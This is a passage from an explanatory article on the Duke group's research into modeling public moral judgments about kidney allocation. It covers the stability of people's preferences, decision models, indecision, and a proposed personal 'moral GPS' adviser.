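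The group ran the experiment twice, with 88 and 89 people. Across all versions of the article, opinion on kidney exchanges moved toward computers by an average of 0.49 points on a five-point scale. Opinion on the other scenarios moved much less, so the change was not just a general shift in favor of computers. The article with both statements had the largest effect, but the basic article, which gave no evidence in favor of computers, seemed to change opinion more than the versions with one added statement.

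Kramer and colleagues suspected that giving people one piece of evidence made them notice that another was missing. In a follow-up, they had 154 people read the basic article and then imagine hearing from a trusted authority that computers already ran some exchanges. This moved people 0.78 points toward computers. Other participants also imagined hearing that there was not yet enough data to say whether computers did the job better than humans, and they moved 0.29 points toward humans.

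The most likely explanation is that people assume a system works if it is in use, but stop assuming this once they learn that nobody has shown that it works. Exposure to the idea alone can't explain the result, since both groups heard that computers were already in use. Another possibility is that simply raising the question of success made people worry about it, which the paper compares to being told that there is no poison in your wine.

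Some of these results are much stronger than others. Each run of the kidney experiment compared four articles across six scenarios, so there were 24 possible effects. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. The small shifts on an unrelated bribery scenario were probably due to chance, because a different version of the article produced them each time. The overall shift on kidney exchanges is more convincing, since it appeared in both runs with p-values of about 0.001 or less. In the follow-up, the difference between the two groups was also very unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence that the second group moved toward humans was weaker (p = 0.033).

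Later research supports the idea that perceived competence matters, but suggests it isn't enough. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes Jackson Lu and colleagues' analysis of 163 studies, which covered more than 82,000 reactions to AI. People preferred AI only when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for it to treat them as individuals. They tended to favor it for detecting fraud, for instance, but not for diagnosing illness.

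A kidney exchange involves both impersonal and personal tasks. Searching hundreds of millions of possible swaps is impersonal, and no human could do it. Deciding whether a patient's drinking should count against them is much more personal. If Lu and colleagues are right, people should be happier to let a computer do the search than to let it rank the patients. Kramer and colleagues asked only who should decide how an exchange selects patients, so their results can't show whether people make this distinction.

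## What did the Duke group go on to do?

After the grant ended in 2018, the Duke group found new funders and kept collecting moral judgments about who should get a kidney. By 2024 it was mostly testing the assumptions behind its own method. Several of the results count against asking people once to compare patients in pairs and turning their answers into scores.

### New funders, old name

Teams of Duke students and faculty worked on moral AI in every academic year from 2017 to 2021. Two of the four teams had the same title as the grant and a third dropped only the word "Robust", so it is easy to give FLI too much credit. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) acknowledge a project called "How to Build Ethics into Robust Artificial Intelligence", but name Bass Connections as its funder and do not mention FLI.

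The teams continued the work on both games and kidneys. According to Duke Bass Connections' *Moral Artificial Intelligence (2018-2019)*, people played the trust game against each other and then rated how wrong their own and their partner's choices were. The team planned to use the ratings to refine game theory. The game was still part of the project two years later, according to Duke Bass Connections' *How to Build Ethics into Artificial Intelligence (2020-2021)*, but neither page lists a paper with a new solution concept. In *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*, Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2022) worked with ethicists at Oxford to ask the British public the question from the first kidney survey, this time about ventilators.

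In 2018 the Templeton World Charity Foundation awarded the three investigators $205,147, slightly more than FLI had, for a project on using AI to improve human moral judgment. OpenAI later awarded a much larger grant, though accounts of its dates differ. Duke University's *Making Moral AI*, the official record, lists a research grant running from July 2022 to June 2026. Press coverage from 2024, including heise online's *Predicting moral decisions*, describes $1 million over three years, ending in 2025. A one-year extension would explain the difference, but the official record doesn't mention one.

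The stated aim was to predict people's moral judgments in medicine, law and business. When TechCrunch asked about the work in 2024, Sinnott-Armstrong said he was not allowed to discuss it, but the group was publishing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), on what to do when people's feedback to an AI changes over time, credits OpenAI and Duke, as do the group's two main studies of how people make kidney choices. Sinnott-Armstrong also disclosed there that he had founded and owned a company called Patient Preference Predictors.

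By then, Conitzer had moved to Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, and Duke University's page *Vincent Conitzer* now lists him as an adjunct professor. Rachel Freedman, whose honors thesis was on the original kidney study, had gone to the University of California, Berkeley, and taken the data with her.

### One set of scores for people who disagree

The original algorithm's single set of scores left no room for minority views. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, used the same survey answers to estimate how much people's views varied. The model came from economics, where researchers use it to study demand for products such as cars:

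value of a patient = *b*₁ × (aged 30) + *b*₂ × (rarely drinks) + *b*₃ × (no cancer) + random error

Each item in brackets is 1 if it is true of the patient and 0 if it isn't. The weights *b* differ from person to person, and the model estimates their average and spread. Whenever a new donor and patient join the exchange, Freedman's algorithm draws a set of weights at random and uses it to value the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Most draws favor young patients, but a few don't. As before, the algorithm uses these values only to break ties.

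Freedman ran 50 simulations of five years each and measured where the chosen patients stood in the randomly drawn rankings, from 1 (the favorite kind of patient) to 8. The median was 4.06 for an algorithm that ignored people's views, 3.66 for the original scores and 3.24 for the new method. All three matched about 62% of patients.

The new method was almost certain to do best in this comparison, because success was measured with rankings from the same random draws it was designed to satisfy, which the other two algorithms never used. A more informative result is that patients' chances were more equal than under the original scores, though less equal than when the algorithm didn't use people's views. In effect, Freedman had built something close to a weighted lottery, in which a minority view sometimes wins. The drawback is that it can also pick a view that nearly everyone rejects.

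### Do people give the same answer twice?

If 60% of answers favor patient A over patient B, six people in ten might always prefer A while the rest always prefer B, or everyone might waver and pick A on six days out of ten. Participants in the original survey judged each pair only once, so the results were consistent with either explanation.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people the same questions repeatedly. They used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit 30 people for one survey and 82 for another. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, and people could complete up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features rearranged to make them harder to recognize. The researchers analyzed answers only from people who answered at least half of the questions,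 19 in the first survey and 52 in the second. They acknowledge support from OpenAI, although time stamps in the data show that the first survey was under way in February 2022, months before the award's official start.

The measure of stability was how often a person gave their more common answer, so it could not fall below 50%. It averaged 99% or more on the three easy pairs in each survey, and 86% to 88% on the three hard pairs in the second survey. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs.

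People were most divided over this pair:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly work hours after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

Participants chose Patient A 53% of the time. Average stability was 86%, compared with the roughly 60% expected if everyone had chosen at random. Most of the split therefore came from people holding different views, though some came from individuals changing their answers.

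Haste doesn't seem to explain the changes. On this pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they kept to it. They changed their answers more often when a Bradley-Terry model of their own choices gave the two patients similar scores. The model predicts this, since two patients with equal scores should each be chosen half the time.

It is a problem for estimating the weights, though. If one patient is better placed in every respect, nearly everyone chooses that patient, and we learn nothing from the answer about how many years of life should outweigh a dependent. Close calls are much more informative, but people are also least consistent on them. "Active learning", in which a program picks each new question to be as informative as possible, could make this worse because it often chooses close calls. Simulations in *On the Pros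 and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) suggest that active learning can still work if people waver only a little and the type of model roughly fits how they judge.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, while models of different people agreed about 74% of the time. The gap may be this small partly because each single-session model was trained on at most 60 answers, while the models of different people used all their sessions. When the researchers had a computer follow one fixed rule in every session, the single-session models still agreed only about 88% of the time. More than half of the apparent inconsistency within each person could therefore come from having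 too few answers.

In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model on the same surveys, and the models predicted about 90% of choices. Adding a measure of stability changed accuracy by less than one percentage point and sometimes lowered it. Most of the pairs were random combinations of features, and many were probably easy to choose between. A model can therefore have high overall accuracy and still be unreliable on the close calls that a tie-breaking algorithm has to settle.

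Boerstler and colleagues concluded that single surveys may be good enough when people's preferences are clear, but that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation should not be based on studies that don't test whether people's answers change. The group's own 2020 study did not test this.

### Thresholds and rules of thumb

Repeating a question shows whether people change their answers, but not how they reach them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans between January and July 2024. Each participant explained their choices between patients in three pairs, two of which came from the hard cases in the repeated survey.

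Many models of moral judgment are linear, meaning they multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. In such a model, a second dependent adds as much to a patient's score as the first. One participant rejected this, saying that whether one child or two lose a parent, "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Half of the participants used thresholds or transformed a feature in some other way that a linear model wouldn't capture. Some considered waiting time only after about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

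How much one feature mattered could also depend on another. Two participants thought dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough that the dependents probably were too. Another gave waiting time more weight when the two patients were similar in other ways. This is harder to model because the value of a long wait then depends on the other patient.

The original kidney study avoided some of these problems by giving each of its eight kinds of patient a separate score. Heavy drinking could count for more in a young patient than in an old one, and the study used only two ages, so the scores could not miss an age threshold. But this approach soon becomes impractical as features are added. It also assumes that a patient's score stays the same whoever the other patient is.

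Four of the 20 participants changed their minds while explaining themselves. One first said that a patient's working hours should not matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life. A model trained on a person's answers from before and after such a change would mix the old view with the new one. Keswani and colleagues proposed combining surveys with short interviews. For decisions that affect everyone, they suggested citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group discusses an issue and tries to agree on a policy.

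The group also developed a more flexible model. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, divide a choice into two stages. A person first simplifies each feature, for example by treating any number of dependents as "some", and then combines the results to compare the patients. In the simplest version, the probability of choosing patient A over patient B is:

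P(A over B) = σ( Σ [*h_i*(A) − *h_i*(B)] )

Here *h_i* is the person's own rule for feature *i*, and σ turns the total difference into a probability between 0 and 1. In a linear model every *h_i* is a straight line, but in the new model it can have steps and curves, and in a fuller version the rule for one feature can depend on another. In the model fitted to one participant, the first dependent mattered far more than the second, and years of life gained mattered only if the patient had no dependents.

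The researchers tested the models on choices from 15 people in the first repeated survey and 40 in the second, and on five simulated people who followed known rules. The average accuracy was:

| Model | First survey | Second survey | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| New two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression (linear) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
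| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the new model was at most one percentage point more accurate than ordinary logistic regression. Logistic regression is itself a Bradley-Terry model with linear scores, so rules of thumb can't explain most of the new model's large lead over Bradley-Terry in the second survey. The stronger argument for the new model is that people can inspect its curves and say whether they recognize their own reasoning. The model recovered the rules of the simulated people, but a curve that predicts real people's choices is still only a hypothesis about how they think.

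### When people can't or shouldn't have to choose

In all of these surveys, people had to pick a patient. The website for the repeated survey had a prototype "flip a coin" button, but the researchers didn't use it. A person who was torn, or who thought both patients had an equal claim, had to choose one just as someone who was certain did.

The group had already begun to study this problem in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), again with kidney patients. The paper offers several mathematical models of indecision. In some, people are undecided when two options are too close in value, while in others indecision depends on how desirable the options are in themselves. The difference matters because people who are torn between two strong claims may be undecided even though they care about both.

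Flanigan and Si (2026), who are at MIT and Harvard and not part of the Duke group, took this further in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They model a person as having several priorities, which may conflict in ways the person can't resolve. In their simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

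Their other objection is harder to meet. Some moral concerns are about a whole policy, and no single choice can express them. Someone might give a kidney to a 30-year-old rather than a 70-year-old in any one case, but object to a system that almost never helped the old. Their answers would all favor the younger patient, so an algorithm trained on those answers would produce the system they object to. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest concerns of this kind at all, even if the researcher suspects that they exist. Neither repeating the questions nor modeling each choice better would help. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly what they want the policy to achieve, and using the answers to interpret their choices.

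### From deciding to advising

The group already aimed to help people notice their own moral errors in 2015, and this aim became more prominent as the difficulties with automatic decisions grew clearer. In 2024 the three investigators published a book, *Moral AI: And How We Get There*. heise online says the book is about how AI could serve as a moral compass and help people make better decisions, including about who gets a kidney.

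In a set of slides, *A vision for the co-evolution of human and artificial moral intelligence*, Schaich Borg calls such an aid a "moral GPS". You would train a model of your own moral views while you were calm and had time to think. You would then inspect and correct it, and perhaps discover something about what you believe. When you faced a real decision, the aid would flag choices that did not fit the model you had said you wanted to use. The group plans to extend the approach from kidneys to other scarce medical resources and to job applications and promotions.

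A personal aid avoids having to combine many people's views into one policy, and it could guard against decisions made in a bad mood. But it assumes that you have a settled view to record when you are calm. The people in the repeated survey were under no pressure and had nothing at stake, yet they still changed their answers on hard cases, usually after thinking for longer. On those cases, the aid might hold you to whatever you thought on the day you trained it.

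Telling people what they value may also change what they value. Chan and colleagues tested this in 2020 with fake feedback. People chose between patients who would live longer and patients with more children to support, after reading a randomly assigned statement about which of the two they cared about more. Some read that an AI had worked this out, and others that the result came from a test by "expert psychologists". In the largest of three experiments, with 369 people, the share of choices favoring longer life was:

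| What people read about themselves | From an AI | From psychologists |
|---|---|---|
| They cared more about life expectancy | 45% | 60% |
| They cared more about dependents | 42% | 42% |

Without any feedback, the figure was 40%. Only the psychologists' statement about life expectancy had a clear effect (p < 0.001). The AI's version had a similar but weaker effect in an earlier experiment (p = 0.056), and no effect in the first, where people made ten choices before they read it. So the evidence that an AI could sway people this way was weak in 2020. People who have trained a model themselves may be harder to sway, but they may also trust it more than a stranger's AI, which the experiments did not test.

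People can also end up letting an AI adviser make the decision. In the 2025 interviews, 13 of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 urged caution and substantial human oversight. One of those who wanted oversight also liked the idea that a person could "do what the computer says, and not have to feel regret or guilt".
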